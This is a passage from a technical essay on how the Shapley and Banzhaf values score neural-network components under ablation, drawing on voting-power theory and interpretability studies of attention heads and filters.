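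i: ½(Vᵢ − V₀) + ½(Vᵢⱼ − Vⱼ)

j: ½(Vⱼ − V₀) + ½(Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ).

Vᵢ and Vⱼ cancel in the sum, leaving Vᵢⱼ − V₀, the merged component's contribution. The Banzhaf values of two components therefore add up to the average effect of switching both together.

Under the Shapley value, the terms do not cancel in the same way, because j is more likely to be off when few of the others are on and more likely to be on when many are. In the earlier game with three heads that must all be on, each head has a Shapley value of 1/3. If two of them merge, the network needs two components, each with a value of 1/2, so the pair's credit drops from 2/3 to 1/2. The pair's Banzhaf score is 1/2 before and after the merger.

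Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, proved that the Banzhaf value is the only value that both has the merging property and credits a component that always adds a fixed amount with exactly that amount. He notes that the Shapley value keeps the total unchanged when all the players merge into one. The Shapley value also has its own consistency property for pairs that merge one after another, according to *Consecutive amalgamations and an axiomatization of the Shapley value* (1995).

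Van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, proved that a score cannot always have all three of these properties: it adds up to the total, leaves a merging pair's sum unchanged and gives idle components zero. In the game with three heads, if the scores add up to the total and treat the heads equally, any two heads have 2/3 before they merge and 1/2 afterwards. Van den Brink also found that the conflict disappears if only connected players can cooperate and their connections contain no loops. A transformer does not meet this condition, because one head's output can reach a later head both directly and through the components between them.

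Lehrer's property means that merging two components preserves their combined Banzhaf score, but the merger can still change the scores of other components. If any one of nine components is enough on its own, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/256. Merging two of them gives the new component 2/256, but it also doubles the score of each of the other seven, because a component is now decisive when seven others are off instead of eight. The group's total rises from 9/256 to 16/256. If the merging continues until one component remains, the total reaches 1. The group's Shapley total is 1 at every stage.

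### Splitting a component into many

The Shapley value keeps a group's total fixed only if the group's contribution to V is separate from everyone else's. Suppose instead that a network needs two heads, A and B, so each scores 1/2 under both indices. If a researcher scores A's 64 output dimensions separately, and the network needs all of them, there are 65 necessary components, each with a Shapley value of 1/65. A's total rises from 1/2 to 64/65 and B's score falls to 1/65, although the network is the same.

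If any one of A's dimensions is enough alongside B, the Shapley values move the other way: B gets 64/65, and A's dimensions together get 1/65. Gafni and colleagues describe the same case with voters. Two voters with equal weights must agree to win. If one of them splits into single votes, the other needs only one of those votes.

The Banzhaf value is no more stable when a component splits into this many parts. A's total falls almost to zero in both cases, while B's value falls almost to zero in the first and rises almost to 1 in the second. But if each dimension adds its own amount to V, splitting A leaves A's total and B's value unchanged under both indices. A real head's dimensions may partly add up and partly interact, so the change could be much smaller than in these examples.

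### Copies of the same component

Han and colleagues studied a similar problem in markets for training data, where a seller can register the same data under several names. They assume that a second copy adds nothing when the first is present, and that a player adds less as more players join. Under these conditions, adding one copy never reduces the seller's total Shapley value and leaves the total Banzhaf value unchanged.

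In one of the paper's examples, a player adds 3 when neither of the two other players is present, 2 on average when one of them is, and 1 when both are. The rows for three and nine copies come from applying the paper's formulas to the same player.

| Copies, including the original | Total Shapley value | Total Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 0.07 |

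Only the first copy to join contributes. With more copies, the first one tends to join earlier, when it has more to add, so the Shapley total rises towards 3. In the Banzhaf calculation, a copy contributes only if coin flips have left all the other copies off, which becomes very unlikely as the number of copies grows. The total Banzhaf value of c copies is the original component's value multiplied by c/2ᶜ⁻¹. For nine copies this factor is 9/256, the same as the group total in the first row of the earlier table.

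A score that rewards copying invites fraud by data sellers. Fraud isn't a concern with network components, but training can produce several that do the same work. If these also have diminishing returns with the rest of the network, the Shapley value will give them more total credit than it would give one of them alone. The assumption that a second copy adds nothing is doubtful for attention heads, because each head adds its output to the residual stream, so two identical heads would contribute twice as much as one. Backup heads fit the assumption better.

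### Limits on the effect of splitting

There are limits on how much a voter's share of the power can change when she splits her votes between two identities. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies such splits. Suppose three voters have 2 votes each, which gives each a share of 1/3 under both indices. One of them then splits into two voters with 1 vote each. If the quota is 6, every vote is necessary, and her combined share rises to 1/2 under both indices. If the quota is 5, it falls to 1/6 under the Shapley–Shubik index and 1/4 under the normalised Banzhaf index. If the quota is 4, it stays at 1/3 under both.

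Splitting a voter can move the two indices in opposite directions. In a game with weights 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 5, splitting the strongest voter into two voters of weight 1 lowers her total Shapley–Shubik index from 2/5 to 1/3 but raises her total normalised Banzhaf index from 5/17 to 1/3. Her total Banzhaf value before normalising stays at 5/16, as Lehrer's property requires, so the rise comes entirely from changes in the other voters' scores.

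Aziz and colleagues proved that when a voter splits in two, its Shapley–Shubik index can rise by at most a factor of 2n/(n + 1) and fall by at most a factor of (n + 1)/2, where n is the number of voters before the split. The normalised Banzhaf index can at most double, and it can fall by at most a factor of n. Under both indices, the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. With 144 voters, a split could in principle reduce a Shapley–Shubik index by a factor of 72.5.

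Gafni and colleagues let any number of large voters split into any number of pieces, while the small voters have one vote each and cannot split. However the large voters divide their votes, their total Shapley–Shubik index is at most twice their share of the votes. If there is only one large voter, she can split into single votes, which makes all the voters equal. This gives her exactly her share of the votes, which is at least half of what her best split would give her. The Banzhaf index has no such limit, whether or not it is normalised.

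The Shapley–Shubik limit applies to voters' power after splitting, which may be much greater than their power before. If one voter has nine votes, nine others have one each, and all 18 votes are needed to pass a motion, the large voter has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/10. If she is split into nine voters with one vote each, their indices add up to 1/2.

Gafni and colleagues also conjecture that splitting never reduces the large voters' combined Shapley–Shubik index by more than half, though a single voter can lose far more. They checked 5.8 million small games and about 1.25 billion possible splits, and the largest reduction they found was by a factor of 1.96.

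A network has no known voting weights, so these limits are not guaranteed to hold for its components. The examples suggest, however, that dividing one part of a network into smaller components for scoring tends to raise that part's total share when nearly everything is necessary, and to lower it when the part contains many substitutes. This matters most when researchers score large and small components together, such as whole MLP blocks alongside single heads.

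### Dividing credit or predicting an ablation

The Shapley value is better suited to dividing credit, as when a researcher reports that a group of heads accounts for half of a network's accuracy. If the group's contribution is separate from the rest of the network's, its members' Shapley values add up to the loss from ablating the whole group, regardless of how many members the network needs or how finely the researcher divides them. The Banzhaf total for nine components with the same joint effect can range from 0.04 to 2.46, depending on how many of them the network needs.

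The Banzhaf value is better for predicting V after random ablations that remove about half the network, because its scores are the slopes of the best linear fit. When the network needs five of nine components, a linear prediction with these slopes accounts for 67% of the variation in V across all 512 coalitions, compared with 44% for a prediction that uses Shapley values as slopes and the best possible constant.

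When any one of the nine components is enough for the network to work, no linear prediction explains much of the variation in performance. The Banzhaf slopes explain only 2% of it, so they predict slightly better than using the average performance for every coalition. The Shapley slopes predict much worse, with an average squared error about 14 times that of using the average. The network works in 511 of the 512 coalitions, but a slope of 1/9 for each component predicts large differences between them.

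Neither index predicts what happens when a researcher removes a few members from the intact group. If the network needs any five of the nine, its performance is unaffected until the fifth removal, when it loses everything the group contributed. Yet the Shapley values of the first four add up to a predicted loss of 44%, and their Banzhaf values add up to an impossible 109%. To find out how many components the network can spare, the researcher has to ablate them in groups of increasing size.

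## How each index credits one strong component among many weak ones

The two indices can disagree even more when one strong component works alongside many weak ones. Suppose one component has 10% of the total weight and 900 others have 0.1% each. The strong component gets 11% of the Shapley credit at almost any quota. Its share of the normalised Banzhaf credit is 92% if the quota is half of the total weight, but 1% if the quota is 60%.

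### Oceanic games

Around 1960, Lloyd Shapley and his colleagues began to study votes with a few large voters and a vast number of tiny ones. They called the tiny voters an ocean, a word Milnor and Shapley chose in *Values of Large Games II* (1978) to suggest a complete lack of order or cohesion.

Suppose one large voter has a share w of the votes and the ocean has the rest, 1 − w. Suppose also that the large voter can neither pass a motion alone nor block one alone, so the quota q lies between w and 1 − w. If each tiny voter says yes with probability t, independently of the others, the ocean's yes votes come to almost exactly t(1 − w), because random differences average out over so many voters. The large voter is decisive if this total falls short of the quota by no more than w:

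q − w ≤ t(1 − w) < q.

Dividing by 1 − w gives the range of t in which she is decisive, from (q − w)/(1 − w) to q/(1 − w). Her b(t) is 1 inside this range and 0 outside it. The Shapley value averages b(t) over all t, so it equals the length of the range:

φ = w / (1 − w).

A higher quota moves the range towards t = 1 without changing its length, so the quota does not appear in the result. Shapiro and Shapley proved the theorem for any number of large voters in *Values of Large Games, I* (1978).

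By this formula, a voter with 10% of the votes has an index of 0.11, one with 20% has 0.25, and one with 40% has 0.67. If the large voter can block a motion alone, part of the range lies beyond t = 1 and does not count. With a quota of 70%, for example, a voter with 40% of the votes has an index of only 0.5.

A second large voter reduces the first one's index. For large voters with weights w₁ and w₂ and an ocean of small voters with total weight α, Leech gives the first voter's index as (w₁/α)(1 − w₂/α). This again holds for any quota, as long as the two large voters together can neither win nor block.

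### Small votes that cancel

Banzhaf values fix t at one half, so the ocean of small voters always splits evenly and supplies half of its α votes. The large voters then play a game among themselves, with the quota reduced from q to q − α/2. Dubey and Shapley proved this in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979), which reports "striking differences" between the two indices.

If one large voter can reach the lowered quota alone and the others cannot reach it without her, she has all the power. Leech works out several cases with a quota of 51%.

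| Weights of the two large voters | Quota left after the ocean's votes | Shapley–Shubik indices | Normalised Banzhaf indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 21% | 0.417 and 0.083 | 1 and 0 |
| 20% and 10% | 16% | 0.245 and 0.102 | 1 and 0 |
| 20% and 20% | 21% | 0.222 and 0.222 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the first two rows, the larger voter can reach the lowered quota alone and the smaller one cannot, so the smaller one never changes the outcome. In the last row, each large voter needs the other. With three large voters of 30%, 20% and 10%, the lowered quota is 31%. The largest voter needs only one of the others to reach it, while those two together reach only 30%, so the normalised indices are 0.6 for the largest voter and 0.2 for each of the others.

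The ocean gets no Banzhaf credit in any of these cases. A tiny voter is decisive only if the other votes fall just short of the quota, which does not happen here when the ocean splits nearly evenly. As the ocean divides into more voters, each voter's chance of being decisive shrinks much faster than the number of voters grows.

### One component of 10% and 900 of 0.1%

A network has a finite number of components, so it matters how closely the indices follow these limits. If weights are counted in units of 0.1%, the strong component has 100 votes and each of the 900 weak ones has one. With a quota of 500, the strong component is decisive when 400 to 499 weak components are on.

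When the components join in random order, the number of weak components that join before the strong one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 900. The strong component is decisive for 100 of these 901 numbers, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 100/901, or 0.111. The count is the same for every quota from 100 to 901. An index of 100/901 is the highest it could have, because Gafni and colleagues proved that when all votes are whole numbers, a voter with k votes among n voters has an index of at most k/n. Each weak component has an index of about 0.001.

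For the Banzhaf value, coin flips leave an average of 450 weak components on, with a standard deviation of 15, so the number on is between 400 and 499 more than 99.9% of the time. A weak component is decisive when the other votes total exactly 499. This happens when either the strong component is off and 499 of the other weak ones are on, or the strong component is on with 399 of them. *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index* (Kurz, 2018) gives the general formula for these counts. Here they add up to C(900, 500) coalitions out of 2⁹⁰⁰, a probability of about one in 9,800.

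The results at four quotas are as follows.

| Quota | Shapley value, strong component | Banzhaf value, strong component | Total Banzhaf value, 900 weak components | Strong component's share of Banzhaf total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.111 | 0.9991 | 0.09 | 91.6% |
| 52% | 0.111 | 0.979 | 1.51 | 39.3% |
| 55% | 0.111 | 0.513 | 11.96 | 4.1% |
| 60% | 0.111 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.9% |

At a quota of 50%, the strong component's Banzhaf value is almost 10,000 times that of a weak one, although its weight is only 100 times as large. At a quota of 60%, the ratio of their Banzhaf values is only about 8. Even with the strong component on, at least 500 weak ones must then be on to meet the quota, and coin flips turn on that many only about once in 2,000 draws.

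The strong component's share of the total can also change much faster than its value. When the quota rises from 50% to 52%, its Banzhaf value falls by only 2%, but its share falls by more than half. The 900 weak components' combined value grows about sixteenfold because coalitions more often fall just short of the quota. Each weak component's value is small, but together they make up a large part of the total.

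Single ablation gives every component zero at all four quotas, because removing even the strong component leaves 900 votes, which is more than enough to meet any of them. At a quota of 50%, a researcher could remove the strong component and any 400 weak ones without affecting the network. So although the strong component has a Banzhaf value close to 1, it is not a hub and is just worth as much as 100 weak components.

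### Pitfall points

In the limit, the strong component has all the normalised Banzhaf power for quotas between 45% and 55% and none outside that range. Weber's *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* (1979) discusses the "pitfall" points where such jumps occur. A pitfall arises when some combination of large voters exactly reaches the lowered quota. The tiny voters are then together decisive so often that their share of the normalised total approaches 100%.

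In Weber's example, three large voters have 40%, 30% and 20% of the votes, the ocean has 10%, and the quota is 55%. The ocean supplies 5%, which leaves a quota of 50% for the large voters. Because 30% and 20% add up to exactly 50%, the normalised indices of all three large voters fall to zero in the limit. If the largest voter takes a tiny share of the votes from the ocean, the indices become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If she gives a tiny share to the ocean instead, each large voter's index becomes 1/3, so she can gain normalised power by giving up votes.

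Weber regards this as a reason to use only the Shapley–Shubik index. He interprets each Banzhaf value as a player's estimate of how often she will be decisive, assuming she will join near the middle of the order. Not everyone can be in the middle, so the estimates are inconsistent, and Weber compares adding them to "adding apples and oranges". The Shapley value is the only semivalue that avoids this problem.

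The complaint about inconsistent beliefs matters less for neurons and attention heads, which have no expectations and whose Banzhaf values are measured under one sampling scheme. A researcher can also leave the values unnormalised, so that the large voters in Weber's example keep substantial scores at the pitfall point. This only partly solves the problem, because a strong component's score can still depend heavily on a quota that the researcher cannot see. In the example with 901 components, raising the quota from 50% to 60% lowers the strong component's unnormalised value from 0.9991 to 0.0005.

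### Shareholders in British companies

Large companies resemble oceanic games because a few big shareholders often vote alongside thousands of small ones. In 2001, Leech used such companies to test which index better matches what people know about corporate control. He collected data on shareholdings above 0.25% in 444 large British companies in 1985 or 1986, leaving out companies with a majority shareholder, and assumed that a simple majority decided each vote.

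The smaller holdings were unknown, so he computed the indices twice. One calculation assumed that as few people as possible held the remaining shares, in blocks of up to 0.25%. The other assumed that the remaining shares were spread among infinitely many holders, each with a negligible stake. The choice made almost no difference to the Shapley–Shubik indices but affected the Banzhaf indices more.

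Sun Life and Liberty show how the two indices differ. In both companies, the largest shareholder had about 22% of the votes. The next largest holding was 3.5% in Sun Life but about 22% in Liberty. The largest shareholder's normalised Banzhaf index was at least 0.98 in Sun Life and between 0.20 and 0.23 in Liberty. Its Shapley–Shubik index was 0.28 in Sun Life and 0.25 in Liberty, so having an equal rival made little difference to that index.

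Leech later reported similar results for Conder Group, where the largest shareholder had 35% of the votes, a normalised Banzhaf index of 0.92 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.51. The second largest shareholder had 12.5% of the votes, a normalised Banzhaf index of 0.003 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.089.

Leech judged the indices against independent evidence of control. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had studied American corporations in the 1920s, using contested votes, press reports and stockbrokers' opinions, and concluded that about 20% of the votes was usually enough for working control. The London Stock Exchange's rules set the threshold for control at 30%. Leech therefore expected the largest shareholder's index to be close to 1 almost always for holdings above 30%, often for 20–30%, sometimes for 15–20%, and almost never below 15%.

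In the table of his results, ranges show the difference between the two assumptions about small holdings.

| Largest holding | Companies | Median Shapley–Shubik index | Median normalised Banzhaf index | Companies with a Banzhaf index above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | 19 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 18 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 0.50 | 0.85–0.91 | 11–14 |
| 20–30% | 85 | 0.30 | 0.37–0.46 | 4–10 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 0.21 | 0.22–0.30 | 0–3 |
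| Under 15% | 268 | 0.09 | 0.09–0.15 | 0 |

Leech rejected the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of shareholder power and found no reason to reject the Banzhaf index. The first conclusion is well supported if power means control, since the Shapley–Shubik index exceeded 0.9 in only three or four companies. The second conclusion is generous, because the Banzhaf index exceeded 0.95 in only 29 to 32 of the 49 companies with a holding above 30%, which is not "almost always", and in at most 10 of the 85 with a holding of 20–30%, which is hardly "often".

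Leech did not establish who actually controlled each of the 444 companies, so the test also relies on general rules of thumb. A quota of one half especially favors a large shareholder under the Banzhaf index, as the example with 901 components shows, so the results may not carry over to networks whose quota is more or less than half of their total weight.

### When power matches weight

Other limit theorems reach the opposite conclusion, that power becomes proportional to weight. They apply when no voter stays large as the number of voters grows. Lionel Penrose suggested in 1952 that, in a large assembly with a quota of one half, a voter's Banzhaf value is roughly

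βᵢ ≈ wᵢ × √(2 / (π Σ wⱼ²)),

where the sum covers the other voters. The total of many independent votes follows a bell curve. A voter is decisive if that total falls within a range as wide as her own weight, so her chance is roughly her weight multiplied by the height of the curve at its centre. Since the height is nearly the same for every small voter, their values are proportional to their weights.

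*Approximating power by weights* (2018) states the modern version, the Penrose limit theorem. At a quota of one half, and under certain conditions, the ratio of two voters' Banzhaf indices approaches the ratio of their weights as the number of voters grows and the largest voter's share of the total weight shrinks to zero. Lindner and Machover proved versions for the Banzhaf index at a quota of one half and for the Shapley–Shubik index at a quota of any fixed fraction of the total weight, according to *Ready for the design of voting rules?* (2014). Their proof requires each type of voter being compared to keep a lasting share of the total weight.

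The 2014 paper conjectured that the Banzhaf result also holds at other quotas. Kurz later showed that it does not. With equal numbers of two-vote and one-vote voters, the ratio of their Banzhaf indices does not approach 2 at any quota other than one half. At a quota of 75%, it approaches about 1.8.

The Shapley–Shubik result is more general. In *Weighted Majority Games Have Asymptotic Value*, Neyman (1988) restates his earlier theorem that the indices of all voters, taken together, come as close as desired to their vote shares. This holds if every share is small enough and the quota is not too close to zero or to the total, relative to the largest weight. Even a voter with 10% of the votes has a Shapley–Shubik index of only 11%, so this index changes gradually between the two kinds of limit.

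Penrose's approximation fails for a voter whose weight is much greater than the typical variation in the other voters' total, because it treats the bell curve as flat over a range as wide as that weight. In the example with 901 components, the variation is 15 votes and the strong component has 100. The formula gives that component a Banzhaf value of 2.66, but the value is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

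A voter with a very small share of the votes can have nearly all the Banzhaf power. Gafni and colleagues describe one voter with 3,200 votes and 64,000 others with one vote each. She has under 5% of the votes. But if the others each vote yes or no at random, their number of yes votes typically differs from 32,000 by only about 126, so at a quota of one half her votes almost always decide the outcome. She therefore has nearly all the Banzhaf power, while her Shapley–Shubik index is about 5%. Kurz proved that a voter's share of the votes can shrink to zero while her share of the Banzhaf power approaches 100%.

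This limits Leech's attempt to reconcile the two kinds of theorem. He proposed that power approaches proportionality as the effective number of voters, defined as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, grows. He compared Conder Group with Aurora, whose largest shareholder had 2.9% of the votes and an index of 3.0% under both measures. But Gafni and colleagues' example has an effective number of about 440, and its Banzhaf power is far from proportional. Leech acknowledges that his result fails for a voter with a relatively large weight, but that exception has to include voters with a few percent of the total if the rest are numerous and small enough.

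### Whether weak components cancel

The Banzhaf results depend on each weak component being on or off independently of the others. When a researcher flips a separate coin for each component, the procedure guarantees this independence, and the Banzhaf value correctly describes how often the strong component makes a difference.

The cancellation is much weaker if the researcher switches off larger blocks. Suppose the 900 weak components sit in nine layers of 100, and each coin flip decides a whole layer. The strong component is then decisive for 126 of the 512 combinations of layers, or about 25%, at a quota of either 50% or 60%. With a separate coin flip for each component, the figures were 99.9% at the 50% quota and 0.05% at the 60% quota.

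Even a weak tendency for components to be on together has a large effect when there are hundreds of them. One way to model this is to draw a single probability for each trial from a beta distribution centered on one half, then keep each component on with that probability. A wider distribution makes any two weak components more correlated. A distribution with no variation gives the Banzhaf value, while a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value and a correlation of 1/3.

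| Correlation between two weak components | Strong component decisive, quota 50% | Strong component decisive, quota 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Banzhaf value) | 99.9% | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | 71% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 21% |
| 1/3 (Shapley value) | 11% | 11% |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any single pair, but it roughly triples the variation in the number of weak components that are on. With a correlation of 0.1, the quota makes little difference, and both results are closer to the Shapley value than to the Banzhaf value.

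Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, notes that the Banzhaf model excludes common biases and partial dependencies among voters. Such dependencies are likely in a network running normally, because its components respond to the same input and later ones take the outputs of earlier ones as input. Gong and colleagues found that in GPT-2-small, the backup heads' outputs vary in size with those of the name movers. This is direct evidence of correlation among a few heads, but not a measurement for the whole network.

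Correlation can also make the heads' total vary less than it would under independence. If some heads push towards an answer when others push against it, their small contributions may cancel more completely. Independent coin flips and a shared keep probability are both poor models of that pattern. To find out how often a strong head decides the answer in normal running, a researcher would need to record how the other heads' contributions vary together across many inputs, then check how often their total is close enough to the tipping point for the strong head to matter.

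## Which ablated networks the average should cover

Both indices average a component's contribution over networks with many other components removed. A trained network may stop working long before half of its components are gone. If so, most of the ablated networks in the average provide almost no information about its components.

### Removal curves and early truncation

Ghorbani and Zou measured how soon a network fails by ablating its filters one at a time, in 100 random orders, and tracking accuracy. Inception-v3 failed completely once about 10% of its filters were gone, and SqueezeNet failed after about 20%. After failing, Inception-v3 gets almost every image wrong because there are 1,000 classes, while SqueezeNet can still be right 40% or 60% of the time by labelling every face as the same gender.

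Early truncation relies on these curves. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, the algorithm stops running the network and records a marginal contribution of zero for every filter still to be removed. For Inception-v3, it truncated most removal orders before reaching 1,500 filters, which saved more than 90% of the evaluations.

Ghorbani and Zou give the threshold for Inception-v3 as 20% accuracy in their list of settings but as 10% in their discussion of truncation. The threshold affects how much credit the filters share, because the marginal contributions along one order add up to the accuracy at the start minus the accuracy at the stop. An order that starts at 74% and stops just below 20% divides about 54 points among the filters, while one that stops just below 10% divides about 64. With either threshold, the scores no longer add up to V(N) − V(∅), the property that is the main argument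 for Shapley values.

The removal curve also shows where Shapley credit comes from. Let f(t) be the network's expected performance when every component stays on with probability t. A small change in t changes every component's chance of being on, so the slope of f is the sum of all the bᵢ(t). The total Shapley credit from keep probabilities between t₁ and t₂ is therefore

f(t₂) − f(t₁).

In Inception-v3, f falls from 74% at t = 1 to almost nothing at t = 0.9, so nearly all the credit comes from keep probabilities above 0.9. The Shapley value also averages over lower keep probabilities, where the network has already failed and even a hub contributes nothing. So a filter's Shapley value is about a tenth of its average contribution to networks that are at least 90% intact.

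### The Banzhaf value of a failed network

Estimating plain Banzhaf values means keeping or removing each filter by coin flip. In Inception-v3, this would leave an average of 8,608 of the 17,216 filters on, with a standard deviation of about 66. Keeping 90% of all the filters would be 105 standard deviations above that average, with a probability of about e^(−6,300). A researcher sampling this way would therefore see only failed networks.

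The true values would be close to zero, and the estimated ranking would be noise. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes gets about one image right in every eight batches of 128. A filter would score well if it happened to be on during the lucky guesses.

The robustness theorem of Wang and Jia does not help here, because it covers only components that differ at every coalition size.

Banzhaf values work better for training data because a model trained on half of the examples usually still works. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) tested how stable the rankings from three semivalues were when the performance measure changed. Banzhaf rankings were the most stable on practically every dataset. On the Titanic dataset, the performance measures agreed best at intermediate coalition sizes, where the Banzhaf value puts its weight. Where the measures agreed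 equally well at all sizes, the three semivalues were about equally stable.

The plain Banzhaf value may suit some networks trained with dropout. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout that switched filters off at random with probability one half, so it trained on the same coalitions that the Banzhaf value averages over. It was 95% accurate, compared with 98% for the first network, and it tolerated the loss of almost half its filters when the lowest-scoring ones were removed first. That test did not remove filters at random, so it does not show how well the network does on a typical Banzhaf coalition.

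### A higher keep probability

The fix is to calculate bᵢ(t) at a keep probability at which the network still works. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes each semivalue as a choice of distribution over coalition sizes. Here, that distribution comes from flipping a biased coin, instead of a fair one, for each neuron or head to decide whether to keep it.

At t = 0.95, each draw would remove about 861 of Inception-v3's filters, and the number would nearly always fall between 775 and 947. Researchers can still compare the average V with and without i, but only one sampled network in twenty lacks i. They therefore need about five times as many networks as at t = 1/2 to get the same precision, if V varies by the same amount.

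The choice of t can decide which components look strong. Suppose V has three separate parts. Ten components together add 1 to V only if all ten are on. Two others together add 1 if at least one is on, and one more adds 0.3 by itself.

| Keep probability | One of the ten | One of the pair | The lone component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single ablation) | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
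| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 (Banzhaf value) | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average over all (Shapley value) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The choice of keep probability determines which components rank first. The ten tie for first at 0.9, the lone component ranks first at 0.8, and the two in the pair tie for first at 0.5.

The Shapley value has the same problem. Suppose these thirteen components belong to a large network that fails whenever more than 10% of it is missing. Their Shapley values become about 0.065 for each of the ten, 0.03 for the lone component and 0.005 for each of the pair, which reverses the order in the table's last row. The network's tolerance for damage in effect sets the keep probability. This is convenient because a researcher can calculate Shapley values without knowing where the network fails. But two networks with the same three parts can get opposite rankings because one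 is more fragile.

### How much other studies remove

Held and Yang stop removing attention heads in each order when fewer than half remain. They do this to avoid setting a performance threshold for each dataset and to favour the effects that heads have in a mostly intact network. Their results suggest that half may still be a lot to remove. In French, ablating five random heads out of 144 lowered the model's accuracy from 77.7% to 73.0%.

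Zhang and colleagues remove at most four of Llama 3 8B's 64 components at a time, so they need to test only about 250 networks instead of 2⁶⁴. They expect the ranking to hold despite this limit because networks with more components removed perform at chance. But the ranking holds only if the omitted contributions are near zero for every component. If two distant layers could replace each other, the method would never remove both, and each would look unimportant.

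Shah and colleagues worried that ablating too many components in COAR would leave a model "no longer representative of the original". They chose the fraction to ablate by checking how far accuracy fell and how closely the outputs before and after ablation were correlated. Ablating 15% of components seriously damaged the convolutional networks but not the image transformer. For the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2, they ablated only 2.5%.

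They also fitted two sets of scores for the same network, one with 5% of filters ablated and one with 10%. The first set better predicted the effects of light ablation, and the second better predicted those of heavier ablation. This is direct evidence that a component's score depends on the level of ablation, so the level should be reported with the score.

Researchers can find a workable level of ablation by first measuring a few removal curves. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) zero-ablates all the heads of 17 models cumulatively, in ranked orders and in five random ones. For a model with 144 heads, five random curves require 720 ablated networks, far fewer than most methods need to calculate the scores.

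### What replaces the missing output

A removal curve depends on both the number of components removed and the values that replace them. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* separates two kinds of damage: deletion, where the network loses the information a component computed about the input, and spoofing, where the replacement value adds misleading information. Spoofing may lead the network to treat the input as a different one, or put it in a state it never encountered in training.

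Replacing a component's output with zero, its mean, or its value on another random input deletes all of the component's information about the current input. Replacing it with the best constant deletes just as much, so any extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing. The paper compares the methods on GPT-2-small's name task, ablating one attention head or MLP block at a time. It also compares them with counterfactual ablation, which uses the component's output on a matching prompt with different names.

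| Replacement | Share of damage from spoofing, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | at least 89% | 0.59 |
| Output on a random other input | at least 82% | 0.83 |
| Mean | at least 67% | 0.83 |
| Best constant | (baseline) | 0.91 |

A score based on zero ablation may therefore mostly measure how much the zeros themselves disrupt the network. The problem could be worse in heavily ablated networks, where many replacement values act at once. In the paper's tests of small circuits with the rest of the network ablated, the best constants gave a much lower loss than even counterfactual ablation. With better replacement values, a network might still work at lower keep probabilities. But a constant that works well for one coalition may not work for another, and fitting new constants for every coalition would take too much computation.

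A milder intervention can also extend the range. Shah and colleagues halved components' activations instead of setting them to zero. In the smallest convolutional network, outputs stayed highly correlated with the originals even when they halved the activations of 30% of the filters. The resulting scores also predicted the effects of zero ablation. However, a halved component still contributes to the output, so the components that can substitute for it may compensate only slightly.

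The choice between zero and the mean as the replacement value matters most when the mean is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical patterns. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where mean activations were close to zero, the drops from zero ablation and mean ablation had correlations of 0.988 or more. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose mean activations are often well away from zero. Much of the research on backup heads uses GPT-2-small, where the replacement value therefore needs particular care, although Gong and colleagues found nearly the same backups with mean ablation.

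Broad comparisons are less sensitive to the choice of ablation method. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct uses different neurons for different domains. In every domain, ablating that domain's own neurons lowered accuracy more than ablating another domain's neurons did, under zero, mean and counterfactual ablation.

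### Unnatural activations

Random coalitions with resampled outputs combine values from different real inputs. Each value is natural, which makes resampling seem safer than using zero, but the combination can be unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two neurons whose natural activations fill a circle of radius r. One input puts the neurons at (r, 0) and another puts them at (0, r). Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second input gives (r, r), which is outside the circle at a distance of r√2 from the centre. They also prove that some combination will fall outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the neurons.

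Some of these departures are harmless because they don't change what later layers compute. Others activate pathways that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which a positive score means class A. They shift class B inputs by the average difference between the classes, and the score becomes positive, as intended. For one of the two inputs, however, the whole effect passes through a unit that is inactive for every natural input. An ablated network could similarly give the right answer through a pathway that the intact network never uses, and both indices would count it as a success.

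An unnatural state can also go unnoticed. In an extended version of Grant and colleagues' example, the intervention changes nothing in some contexts but makes the network predict a third class in others. Ruling this out would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice. They reduce the problem by adding a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. They developed the penalty for interventions that learn which directions to change, so it does not directly apply to switching off whole components.

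How much this matters depends on the claim, as Grant and colleagues stress. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that ablation pushes activations away from their usual range, but they aim only to predict the result. Unusual activations are a much greater concern for someone explaining how the intact network works than for someone who plans to delete filters and needs to know what happens without them.

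### Light damage and hidden redundancy

People use the intact network, which is a reason to average over networks close to it. A head's contribution to a network that has lost half of its other heads may be weak evidence of its normal role, and unnatural activations probably become more common as more components are ablated.

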